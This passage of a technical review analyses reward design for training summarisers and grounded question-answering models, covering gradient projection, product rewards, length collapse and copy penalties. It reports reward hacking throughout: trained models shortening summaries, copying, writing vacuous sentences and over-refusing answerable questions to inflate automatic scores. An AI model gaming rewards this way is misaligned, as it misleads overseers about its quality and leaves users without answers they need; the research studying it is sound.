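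Yu and colleagues also say that conflicting gradients do no harm by themselves. Simply adding them causes problems when one is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then helps one task less, and harms the other more, than the gradients indicate.

With four scores, the program can remove the conflict between relevance and fluency, then bring part of it back with a second projection against faithfulness. The order of the projections therefore affects the result, and Yu and colleagues choose it at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks.

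### How much the remedies added

Both remedies raised the average score from 0.864 to 0.886. Summing the losses had already raised it to 0.878, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without either remedy. The standard deviation across the three runs was 0.006 for the lowest-score reward and 0.003 for projection. Ryu and colleagues report no standard deviation for the summed losses, so the remaining gap of 0.008 is hard to judge.

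The choice of optimiser made a larger difference than that gap. On CNN/DailyMail, BART-base averaged 0.867 before reinforcement learning. Projection raised this to 0.869 with plain gradient descent and to 0.891 with Adam. Ryu and colleagues did not report a summed-loss run on this dataset, so the benefit could have come from Adam alone.

A newer experiment outside summarisation also casts doubt on projection. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to be helpful and harmless. Its average scores were 5.21 for helpfulness and 6.71 for harmlessness with projection, and 5.19 and 6.70 with a plain sum of gradients. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. No conflicts arose in either version, so the projection rule never changed anything.

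Fang and colleagues' own method reached 5.59 and 6.90, mainly by reducing the influence of the larger gradient when the two gradients already agreed. Ryu and colleagues do not report how often their four gradients conflicted, so removing conflicts may also have contributed little to their gain.

Song and colleagues, who multiply the scores instead, argue that pairwise projection takes too much computation for large language models. Four scores need four separate gradients, each as large as the model, and up to twelve projections per update. The lowest-score reward needs only one gradient.

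However, Fang and colleagues used projection with two rewards while training every parameter of their model on maths problems. The run took 21.9 hours on eight GPUs, but they give no comparable time for a plain sum. Most of the extra time and memory goes into computing and storing the separate gradients, since the projections need only simple arithmetic. For a model of this size, the doubtful benefit is a better reason to avoid projection than the extra time and memory.

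### Shorter summaries with less in them

The trained summarisers wrote much less. BART's and T5's summaries of bills changed as follows:

| Summariser | Words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| BART, imitation only | 73.2 | 0.336 |
| BART, lowest score | 39.5 | 0.284 |
| BART, projection | 37.0 | 0.276 |
| T5, imitation only | 74.6 | 0.365 |
| T5, lowest score | 63.6 | 0.351 |
| T5, projection | 56.0 | 0.340 |

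The drop in ROUGE-L is weak evidence of lost quality, because ROUGE often gives longer summaries higher scores. Summaries from PEGASUS, an older model that Ryu and colleagues included for comparison, averaged 193 words and had the highest ROUGE-L, at 0.431.

QuestEval is more informative because it also measures whether the summary answers questions drawn from the document. On BillSum, it rose slightly for BART-large, from 0.424 to 0.435 with the lowest-score reward and 0.432 with projection. On CNN/DailyMail, where BART-base's summaries also became shorter, it fell from 0.594 to 0.555 and 0.556 respectively. That drop is many times the variation between runs, and it left the two trained models below all the other summarisers in the comparison. UniEval's faithfulness score rose slightly on the same articles, so the drop is most likely due to missing content.

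The other measures in the paper cannot rule this out. Ryu and colleagues report only the precision half of BERTScore, which measures how well the summary's words match something in the reference but doesn't account for what the summary leaves out. They also report a coverage of about 90%, but coverage measures how much of the summary is copied, so a summary consisting of one copied sentence could score 100%.

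One of the paper's examples, a news story about a man who stole a phone from someone who lay dying in the street, shows both a gain and a loss. The original BART summary gives the circumstances in detail but breaks off at "The next morning". The projection-trained model wrote two complete sentences about the theft and the man's failure to appear in court, but left out the most important fact in the story, that the victim was dying. It also wrote "a previous court" where the original had "a previous court hearing".

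The broken ending suggests that the original model sometimes hit a length limit. If so, shorter summaries would score higher on fluency simply because the model could finish its last sentence. Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval's fluency score partly on text with missing words, so it probably penalises unfinished sentences.

T5's results suggest that summaries can score higher on these qualities without being shortened so much. With projection, T5's average UniEval score rose from 0.830 to 0.866, a larger gain than either BART model made on BillSum, while its summaries became 25% shorter, compared with 49% for BART. So at least part of BART's shortening probably came from its training rather than from a real conflict between length and quality.

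### The discount factor and length

Ryu and colleagues found that they could control summary length with the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. A reward that arrives k tokens later counts γᵏ times as much. They normally used γ = 0.9. On BillSum, larger values produced shorter summaries.

Their explanation is that a larger γ gives more influence to the UniEval reward at the end of the summary. Relevance was often the lowest of the four scores, and they believe the policy raised it by keeping only the most important sentences. This explanation fits the lowest-score reward best, because projection uses all four scores.

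The usual expectation is the reverse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that when the only reward comes at the end, a γ below 1 makes that reward worth less in a longer text and so favours shorter texts. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used this effect in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* to shorten a model's reasoning on maths problems without lowering its accuracy. Their theory applies to values of γ close to 1.

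The two results may be compatible because γ also determines how far back the final reward can influence the text. At a γ of 0.9, a token 10 places before the end receives 35% of the final reward and a token 40 places back receives 1.5%, so the policy can learn little about its early choices, including which points to cover. At 0.99, a token 40 places back receives 67%.

Raising γ from a low value may therefore help the policy learn the short style that earns higher UniEval scores, while lowering it slightly from 1 strengthens the incentive to write short texts. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) supports the explanation for raising γ. In its maths experiments, performance fell when the discount factor for correct answers was too low, and a higher factor gave the model proper credit for choosing the right answer early.

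PPO may also have shortened the summaries without any preference in UniEval. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the way PPO spreads a final reward over T tokens. For γ = 1 and a common setting of another parameter, λ, below 1, the average loss is roughly proportional to:

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

R is the amount by which the final reward exceeds the value model's last prediction. If R is positive, a text half as long gets twice as much reinforcement per token, even if it is no better. UniEval scores are never negative, which could keep R positive early in training. Once the value model predicts the scores well, R should be negative about as often as positive, so the effect should weaken.

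The KL penalty may also push the model towards shorter summaries, because each extra token tends to increase the total penalty. Ryu and colleagues did not separate these causes or test how changing γ affected summary quality.

### Ratings by people, and the score used for both training and testing

Three experts with experience of government documents rated BART's summaries of ten bills. They scored three versions of each summary from 0 to 5, so each average below is based on 30 ratings.

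| Summariser | Comprehension | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.11 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.76 |
| Lowest score | 4.73 | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.74 |
| Projection | **4.80** | **4.42** | **4.55** | **4.75** |

The experts also preferred the trained models' summaries overall. The gains are large for a 0-to-5 scale, and Ryu and colleagues report them as statistically significant, but ten documents are too few to show how the summarisers handle different kinds of bill. The experts did not see summaries from either summed version, so their ratings are evidence for reinforcement learning with UniEval but not for either way of summing its scores.

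Their questions also favoured short summaries. The question for conciseness, which improved most, was whether the summary was short enough. The question for salience was whether it contained only important information. As in Roit and colleagues' study, no question was about whether anything important was missing.

These ratings matter because the main test used the same UniEval scores as the training. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), a paper on machine translation, calls this problem metric interference, in which a metric's flaws influence both the model's output and the evaluation of that output. Ryu and colleagues describe BART-large as comparable to GPT-4, a much larger model, because the two models averaged 0.886 and 0.904 on BillSum. But only BART-large was trained to raise that score, so the comparison favours it.

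They also had ChatGPT grade the summaries, and it too preferred the trained models. This offers some protection against errors peculiar to UniEval, but ChatGPT's instructions defined the four qualities much as UniEval does, so it may miss the same flaws. For relevance, ChatGPT had to check whether the summary contained only the important information, and a summary that omits half of the bill can pass that check.

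*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for metrics that also serve as incentives. A score should fall when someone removes relevant information, and it should not rise when someone changes a text only to raise the score.

UniEval's relevance score was poorly trained for the first of these tests, because Zhong and colleagues made its irrelevant examples by replacing sentences, not by removing them. The training data therefore contained many summaries with the wrong content but few that were well written and missing content. A policy trained on UniEval's scores could leave out important facts and lose little reward.

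## Multiplying the scores, and the collapse of summary length

Song and colleagues used the same four UniEval scores to train a much larger summariser, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO instead of PPO. On BillSum, the collection of US bills, adding the scores with equal weights raised fluency from 0.820 to 0.912 but lowered faithfulness from 0.843 to 0.823.

Training BART-large on the same kind of sum had reduced its fluency, so equal weights do not determine which quality suffers. Here, though, the sum rises despite the loss of faithfulness, because fluency gains 0.092 and faithfulness loses only 0.020. The weight on faithfulness would have to be more than 4.6 times the weight on fluency for the sum to fall. Most people who need to know a bill's effects would prefer the clumsier, more accurate summary.

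Putting the scores on a common scale first would not rule out such exchanges. GDPO (group decoupled policy optimisation), a variant of GRPO, normalises the rewards separately within the group before combining them. But *RVPO* (2026) explains that a high score on one objective can still make up for a very low score on another.

### Why UniEval alone made the summaries shrink

Song and colleagues report that the length of the summaries collapsed when UniEval was the only reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that reason step by step, whose outputs can suddenly become much shorter and less accurate under GRPO. The usual trigger in those models is a penalty that developers add to discourage wordiness. UniEval contains no explicit penalty for length, so something else must have made the summaries shorter.

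The way UniEval calculates its scores is a likely cause of the collapse in length. Zhong and colleagues score faithfulness and fluency by averaging each over a summary's sentences. If three sentences score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 for faithfulness, the summary scores 0.85. Deleting the third sentence raises the score to 0.925, and deleting the second as well raises it to 0.95. An average cannot exceed its highest value, so a policy can always do at least as well on either quality by keeping only the sentence that scores highest on it.

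The coherence score does little to discourage very short summaries, because a single sentence has no other sentences to fit with. That leaves relevance, the only one of the four scores for which UniEval compares the summary with a human-written reference. But UniEval scores relevance using the question "Is this summary relevant to the reference?", and a single sentence on the right subject can be relevant to a reference without covering most of it.

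GRPO may have sped up the collapse, because its original form also reinforces each token of a good short summary more than each token of an equally good long one.

### A reward for the usual amount of compression

Song and colleagues countered the collapse with a length reward based on the compression ratio of human summaries:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{1}{1 + (x/16)^2}$$

Here x is the distance between the summary's compression ratio and the average ratio for human summaries. The scale of 16 makes sense only if the compression ratio is article length divided by summary length, as Grusky and colleagues define it. The inverse would normally lie between 0 and 1, so the reward would hardly change.

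The reward is 0.8 at x = 8, 0.5 at x = 16 and 0.2 at x = 32. To see what this means in words, take a 700-word article and suppose that human summaries have an average ratio of 14, which makes the target 50 words:

| Length of summary | Compression ratio | x | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 words (the whole article) | 1 | 13 | 0.60 |
| 100 words | 7 | 7 | 0.84 |
| 50 words | 14 | 0 | 1.00 |
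| 32 words | 22 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 23 words | 30 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 15 words | 46 | 32 | 0.20 |

The formula treats distances above and below the average ratio alike, but it penalises short summaries more than long ones. A summary twice as long as the target scores 0.84, while one half as long scores 0.57. Even a copy of the whole article scores 0.60. The reward therefore works well against collapse but does little to prevent wordiness. Li and colleagues' reward for multi-document summarisation depends on the difference in tokens, so a summary that is 20 tokens too long gets the same score as one that is 20 tokens too short. They needed to penalise excess length equally because their summaries had been growing.

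A length reward also does not measure what the summary contains. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) tested a length penalty alone on a model that condenses long stretches of reasoning so that it can continue from the summary. The summaries had a median length of 139 tokens and only 1.7% reached the length limit, but accuracy fell sharply. Song and colleagues therefore still depended on the UniEval scores, and on the rule for combining them, to get the right content into the summary.

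### How the product works

Their rule replaces addition with multiplication. For each quality, the program finds the lowest score among the summaries in the group, subtracts it from every summary's score, and adds 0.1. It then multiplies the results:

$$R_i = \prod_{k}\Big(s_i^{(k)} - \min_j s_j^{(k)} + 0.1\Big)$$

Here $s_i^{(k)}$ is the score of summary i on quality k, and the minimum is taken over all the summaries of that article. Song and colleagues call the method hypervolume optimisation. In multi-objective optimisation, the hypervolume is the volume of the region between a reference point and the outcomes achieved. For a single outcome with two scores, the region is a rectangle, and its area is the product of the two scores' distances from the reference point. With four scores, the region is a four-dimensional box.

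If the lowest score in a group is 0.5 on each of two qualities, a summary with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 gets (0.4 + 0.1) × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.10, and one with 0.75 on both gets 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225. Both pairs of scores add up to 1.5, but the balanced summary's product is more than a fifth higher. A third summary with scores of 1.0 and 0.5 also has a sum of 1.5. Because it has the lowest score on the second quality, its product is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, less than half that of the balanced summary.

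Multiplying the scores rewards an improvement in the weaker score more than an equal improvement in the stronger one. For the summary with 0.9 and 0.6, raising the higher score by 0.05 increases the reward by 10%, while raising the lower one by 0.05 increases it by 25%. Improving the stronger score still raises the reward, unlike in Ryu and colleagues' lowest-score reward, which rises only when the weakest quality improves.

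The added constant controls how strict the rule is. Without it, a summary that came last on any quality would get zero, even if it trailed the others by only 0.01. With a constant of 0.1, that summary's factor is 0.10, about 9% below the next one's 0.11. Coming last therefore lowers the product substantially only when the other summaries are well ahead. In the two-quality example, the balanced summary's advantage over the one with 0.9 and 0.6 would be 50% with a constant of 0.01 and only 1.5% with a constant of 1. A large constant makes multiplication behave almost like addition, so the constant partly takes over the role of the weights.

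### A reward that depends on the other samples

GRPO always compares a summary with the rest of its group, but with a weighted sum the other summaries cannot change which of two summaries scores higher. With this product they can. Suppose one more summary joins the group, with 0.5 on faithfulness and only 0.2 on relevance:

| Faithfulness | Relevance | Sum | Product, lowest relevance 0.5 | Product, lowest relevance 0.2 |
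|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | **0.1225** | 0.2275 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.10 | **0.25** |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The three summaries have not changed, but the balanced one has dropped from first place to last. The poor summary added to the group widened the range of relevance scores, so a score of 0.5 or 0.6 no longer looks weak. A policy trained this way may be pushed towards balance on one article and away from it on another, depending on the worst summary it sampled for each. Some of this should average out over many groups, but the product does not apply a consistent standard of balance.

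Multiplying four factors also spreads the rewards unevenly. Suppose four summaries each have the same factor on all four qualities: 0.5 for the first summary, 0.4 for the second, 0.3 for the third and 0.2 for the fourth. If the factors are added, the summaries' GRPO advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If they are multiplied, the advantages are 1.61, 0.05, −0.69 and −0.97, so the second-best summary gets almost no reinforcement.

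The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean. Using it would keep the product's ranking and, in this example, restore the first set of advantages. *C-MORAL* (2026) combines GRPO with a geometric mean to train language models that modify molecules, a task in which each candidate must satisfy all its constraints together.

### An earlier product reward, and rules that allow no failure

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) had already multiplied scores in *Keep it Simple*, where they trained GPT-2 to rewrite news paragraphs in simpler language. They multiplied scores for simplicity, fluency and salience, each between 0 and 1, because a drop in any one of them sharply lowers the product. They took the salience score from *The Summary Loop*, but increased the share of original words blanked out to about 40%, since a simplified text should keep nearly all of the original content.

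They also trained versions that each lacked one score. Without the fluency score, the model wrote fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated.", because short phrases count as simple. Without the salience score, it left out facts, including the rover's 3,000 days on Mars.

Two further factors, which Laban and colleagues call guardrails, could only be 1 or 0, and a 0 in either made the whole reward 0. The first was 0 if the output was shorter than 0.6 times or longer than 1.5 times the original paragraph. 98% of human simplifications fell within these limits. The second was 0 if the output contained a name that the original did not. The length guardrail prevents a collapse in length more firmly than the curve of Song and colleagues, which lowers the reward for a very short text but never to zero. The rule about names is cruder, since it also penalises a correct change from "La Paz"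 to "Bolivia".

People who read the finished system's texts completed a comprehension task 18% faster on average than people who read the originals, with no loss of accuracy. This supports the system as a whole, but it does not compare multiplying the scores with adding them.

Zero rewards can leave a model with nothing to learn from. Laban and colleagues sampled several outputs for each paragraph and compared each reward with their average, so if every output broke a guardrail, all of them scored zero and the model learned nothing from that paragraph. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes the same problem for GRPO with an all-pass reward, which is 1 if an output passes every check and 0 otherwise. An output that fails one check gets the same reward as an output that fails all of them. The small constant in Song and colleagues' product largely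 avoids this. A summary that comes last on one quality still gets a reward above zero, and a better score on any quality where it is not last raises that reward. On the quality where it comes last, its factor stays at 0.1 until it scores higher than another summary.

### The results on news

On CNN/DailyMail, multiplying the scores raised the overall UniEval score from 0.922 with ordinary GRPO to 0.943. Relevance fell from 0.954 to 0.934. If the overall score is the plain average of the four, as in Ryu and colleagues' results, the average of the other three rose from about 0.911 to 0.946. A rule for balance should have this effect, lowering the leading score slightly and raising the average of the rest.

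The rise in the total is harder to explain. If a policy had fully maximised the sum of the scores, no other policy of the same kind could have a higher sum. The ordinary GRPO run must therefore have fallen short of the maximum, optimised a somewhat different objective, or done worse on the test articles than in training. The product may have given GRPO a more useful signal during training, so the result doesn't show that a sum is unable to express the balance reached with the product.

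The gap of 0.021 measures the effect of multiplication only if the ordinary GRPO run had the same length reward. If that run used the UniEval scores alone, the two policies were trained on different rewards, and it is unclear which this would favour. A policy without a length target can be optimised for UniEval scores without that constraint, but a policy whose summaries have collapsed to almost nothing may have little left to improve. The cleanest test would train four models, using addition and multiplication, each with and without the length reward.

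Song and colleagues report no human ratings, and they tested the summariser on the same scores they had trained it to raise. The risk of it learning UniEval's faults is probably greater here than with BART. UniEval is built on T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, so the policy was several times larger than the model scoring it. Zhong and colleagues also made all of UniEval's artificial summary errors from CNN/DailyMail articles, so summaries of US bills are further from its training data.

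The comparison with GPT-4 needs the same caution. Song and colleagues conclude that their model performs comparably while writing shorter summaries, but ordinary GRPO already averaged 0.922 on CNN/DailyMail, against 0.921 for GPT-4. Their GPT-4 figures are identical to those of Ryu and colleagues, who used an improved version of the test set because they considered the original references poor. UniEval's relevance score depends on the reference, so the numbers are comparable only if both groups used the same version.

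Those figures also raise doubts about how well UniEval scores summaries from strong models. It gave GPT-4 0.840 for faithfulness on the news articles and BART-base, a far smaller model trained only to imitate reference summaries, 0.952. GPT-4 may have made more errors, but UniEval may also have given higher scores to sentences that BART had copied. Raters could settle this by checking the claims in both sets of summaries.

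### Making a sum behave like "and"

Multiplication can also be hidden inside a sum, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used this to train a chat assistant to be both helpful and harmless. They had a separate reward model for each quality, trained on human comparisons like those of Stiennon and colleagues, and transformed each reward r before adding:

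$$u = \sum_{k}\log \sigma\big(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}}\big) \qquad\qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, one that is just good enough. As in the earlier formula for human choices, σ turns the difference into the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. If "good" means better than the reference, and judgements of the different qualities are independent for any given answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect.

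Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers. The first has a probability of 0.9 of beating the reference on each quality, and the second has 0.45 on one quality and 0.99 on the other. The raw rewards add up to 4.39 for both answers, so the ordinary sum scores them equally. The probabilities of being good on both qualities are 0.81 and 0.45. With a KL coefficient of 1, the transformed reward therefore multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by about 1.8, compared with the starting model. With a coefficient of 0.1, the factor would be about 400.

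The transformation also limits how much the policy can gain by improving an answer that is already good. Raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies an answer's odds by about 10 under the raw reward and by 1.01 under the transformed one. A reward model can hardly measure such a small difference reliably, so the raw reward pushes the policy hard towards what may be noise. In training for a single quality, the transformed reward led to fewer answers in list form and fewer that just told the user to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models overvalued.

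To test combined rewards, Wang and colleagues compared their transformed reward with weighted sums at nine weights and reported the best of these sums. An answer counted as a win only if a larger evaluator, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median answer on both qualities. The transformed reward won more often at every strength of KL penalty.

Part of this gain came from the combining rule, not just from reduced reward hacking. The transformed reward was already ahead when the policy had barely moved from its starting point, where there is little hacking. It was also ahead when Wang and colleagues skipped reinforcement learning, sampled up to 191 answers from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. That test rules out the training algorithm as an explanation, which Song and colleagues' comparison does not. However, the evaluator learned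 from the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their faults and cannot replace new human ratings.

The developer still has to set priorities with this method. Raising the reference for one quality makes that quality harder to satisfy, so training concentrates on it more. For the reinforcement learning runs, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference so that roughly a quarter of the starting model's answers exceeded it. The reference also has to suit the prompt. In a test on helpfulness alone, using the same reference for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward.

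With Song and colleagues' product, a bad sample can reverse the order of two better ones. That cannot happen here, because the reference depends on the prompt and not on the other answers in the group. For a summariser, UniEval's scores are already estimated probabilities of a "yes", so the nearest equivalent would be to add the logarithms of the four scores. Roit and colleagues' entailment reward is the logarithm of a single score.

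The assumption that the judgements are independent is doubtful for summaries, since UniEval's relevance and coherence scores overlap. If two scores of 0.8 reflect exactly the same judgement, the probability that the summary is good on both is 0.8, but multiplying them gives 0.64. Multiplication therefore penalises the same fault twice, and training puts more pressure on that fault than the developer intended.

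## Copying, shortening and refusing: penalties that move the problem

A faithfulness score rewards copying no matter how it is combined with other scores. To counter this, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) subtracted a penalty for copied text in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. Their model copied much less but refused to answer most questions.

Their model received a question and one to five retrieved passages, and wrote a long answer using only what the passages contained. As in summarisation, the source text has to support every sentence. But here, which information matters depends on the question, and the model may decline if the passages don't contain the answer.

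### Why the reward pays for copying

The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that an automatic checker judged to be supported by the passages. The checker estimated the probability that the passages supported each sentence, and counted the sentence as supported if that probability was at least 0.5. To detect copying, a program marked every run of at least five words that also occurred in the passages. A sentence counted as copied if these runs covered at least half of it, and as authored otherwise.

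Let ρ be the share of sentences that are copied, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and $s_a$ the share of authored sentences that it accepts. The reward is then:

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Before any of this training, the researchers sampled Qwen3.5-9B's answers to questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. The checker accepted 95.8% of the copied sentences and 84.7% of those the model wrote itself. At these rates, an answer with 40% copied sentences scores 0.847 + 0.4 × 0.111 = 0.891 on average, and one copied throughout scores 0.958. The model can therefore gain about seven points by copying more, without making its own sentences more reliable.

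The checker's preference for copied sentences is justified. In a collection of model-written responses in which people had marked the errors, 12.2% of newly written sentences contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences. The reward is therefore a reasonably accurate measure of support, but a poor measure of whether the response is a good answer, because it doesn't take the question into account.

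### One reward, several shortcuts

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways, with these results on ASQA:

| Training | Reward | Copied | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | **45.5** |
| GRPO | **98.9** | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
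| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Exact match measures how many of the known short answers appear in the text. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it with only the question as evidence, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The vacuous column gives the share of vacuous sentences among the supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

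Plain GRPO almost doubled copying, and 81% of the trained model's answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. The model must also have picked safer sentences to reach a reward of 98.9, because fully copied answers would have averaged only 95.8 at the original rates. Picking safer sentences is easier in an answer of 14 words.

The shortening probably did more damage than the copying. In another run, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two existing answers. Copying rose to 53.4%, but the answers still averaged 56 words and exact match fell only to 41.8.

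Copying rose even when the two answers in each DPO pair had almost equal levels of copying, though only to 44.9%. A likely reason is that the checker also favours close paraphrase. It accepted 91.4% of the authored sentences whose wording was closest to the passages and 74.8% of those whose wording was furthest from them.

Llama-3.1-8B, trained with plain GRPO on the same reward, found a different shortcut. Its copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6% as it learned to write sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which earned a reward of 99.8 and an exact match of 0.5. A developer who tracked only the reward and the amount of copying would have considered the run a great success.

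### Why the penalties left other ways out

The KL penalty discourages any change from the starting model, good or bad. Suppose one four-sentence answer is fully supported and another has one unsupported sentence, so that their rewards differ by 0.25. With the coefficient used here, β = 0.04, Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by $e^{0.25/0.04}$, or about 500. A factor this large can make a refusal likely even if the starting model rarely refuses. On ELI5, a set of questions not used in training, refusals rose from 4.3% to 45.9%.

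Pham and colleagues argue that no value of β would solve the problem, because a larger β would reduce both the shortcut and the gain in reward. This follows from the formula, but they did not train with other positive values, one of which might have given a better compromise.

The copy penalty subtracts λ times the copied share of the answer's words, where λ is the difference $s_c - s_a$ on the training questions (0.071 for this model). This roughly cancels the second term of the equation, leaving a reward of about $s_a$ however much the model copies. But a refusal copies nothing, so it earns the full reward of 1 if the checker accepts it. Once copying no longer raised the reward, refusing became one of the easiest ways to score well.

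A refusal can also count as vacuous, since a question on its own does not contain its answer. This would explain why the vacuous share and the refusal rate are close in the last row of the table. Many refusals were wrong. Across all models and question sets, a language model judged that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47.2% of the cases where a model trained with the copy penalty refused to answer.

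Averaged over five question sets, the copy penalty led Qwen3.5-9B to decline 79.7% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B only 7.0%, though Llama's answers shrank from 50 words to 40. The researchers trained each penalised model once, so part of this difference may be due to chance.

Explicit credit for declining can cause the same collapse. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for making language models more truthful, including KnowRL, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average. This is more than the 1 point for declining only when p is above two thirds, so this part of the reward favours declining on hard questions. Runs with the published learning rate, or without initial imitation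 training, all collapsed into refusals.

### Credit for sentences the model writes itself

GRPO makes these shortcuts worse because it assigns the whole answer's advantage to every sentence in it. Pham and colleagues call a sentence grounded if it is written by the model rather than copied, says more than the question and is supported by the passages. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise 75.5% of the grounded ones and 72.0% of the copied ones, so it would favour both types almost equally often.

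Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the comparison. A sentence gets no credit if it is copied or vacuous. Otherwise its credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

$$\text{credit} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

This gives 0 when p is 0.5 or below, 0.26 when p is 0.6, 0.85 when p is 0.9 and 1 when p is 1. The program then subtracts the average credit of all sentences in the eight sampled answers from each sentence's credit, and divides the result by the standard deviation.

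Suppose a group has just two answers. The first consists of one copied sentence and two grounded ones, and the second of two grounded sentences and one unsupported one. If every grounded sentence earns full credit, the advantages are:

| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, copied | +1.00 | −1.41 |
| First answer, grounded (two) | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, grounded (two) | −1.00 | +0.71 |
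| Second answer, unsupported | −1.00 | −1.41 |

GRPO encourages the copied sentence and discourages two good ones because it gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. Under ASC, a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever any sentence in the group earns credit.

This guarantee does not cover close paraphrase, which counts as authored. A policy could also learn to copy just under half of each sentence, but that did not happen here. After ASC training, 9.2% of authored sentences had a copied share between 40% and 50%, down from 11.3% before.

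### Results on unseen questions

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on five question sets, three of which they had not used in training. Their main measure was the share of authored sentences that a separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged unsupported. Leaving out copied sentences serves much the same purpose as Ladhak and colleagues' comparison of summarisers that copy equally often.

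ASC lowered this error rate by a median of 38% on the three unseen sets. The rate fell from 6.0% to 3.4% for Qwen3.5-9B on ELI5, and from 40.5% to 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the models copied less and refused less often than before training.

The human check supports the direction of this result but suggests a smaller effect. Two annotators, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged one authored sentence per answer for 250 ELI5 questions. They found 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a reduction of 25%. Gemma's figures for the same model and question set imply a reduction of 38%.

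The number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. Part of this increase comes from rewording, because replacing a copied sentence with an authored one raises the count without telling the reader anything new. The share of a reference answer's key points that the model's answer conveys is a better measure of information, and it rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%.

Two language models also compared whole answers. They counted a tie as half a win, so 50% means that the trained model's answers were as good as the starting model's:

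| Training | Wins, judged by Gemma | Wins, judged by Mistral | Key points conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| KL and copy penalties | 34.8% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Support reward for each sentence | 49.5% | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| ASC | **51.0%** | **49.1%** | **46.8%** |

ASC therefore left overall quality about the same. In 75 pairs, the human annotators preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the starting model's 12 times, and the rest were ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

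The method in the third row of the table is ASC's closest competitor. It uses the same comparison between sentences, but gives full credit to every supported sentence, copied or not. On three of the four models it had a lower average error rate than ASC, for example 14.7% against 16.1% on Llama-3.2-3B. Pham and colleagues rule out most of these results because the models copied noticeably more than before training. That makes sense for a developer who wants a model to explain things reliably in its own words, but a reader who only wants correct information may not mind the copying.

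The researchers removed one part of ASC at a time to test what each part does. When they kept its credits but went back to whole-answer advantages, Qwen3.5-9B's average copying was 25.1%, compared with 28.1% for the starting model and 22.2% with full ASC. Refusing credit to copied sentences therefore accounts for just over half of the reduction in copying, while comparing sentences mainly reduces errors. Without the test for vacuous sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

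ASC also creates a problem, because it usually gives no credit for a refusal, even a correct one. Gemma judged that the passages lacked the answer in 85.4% of the cases where the starting models refused. After ASC training, the models answered most of these questions, and Gemma preferred the original refusal about two-thirds of the time.

### Earlier rewards for parts of an answer

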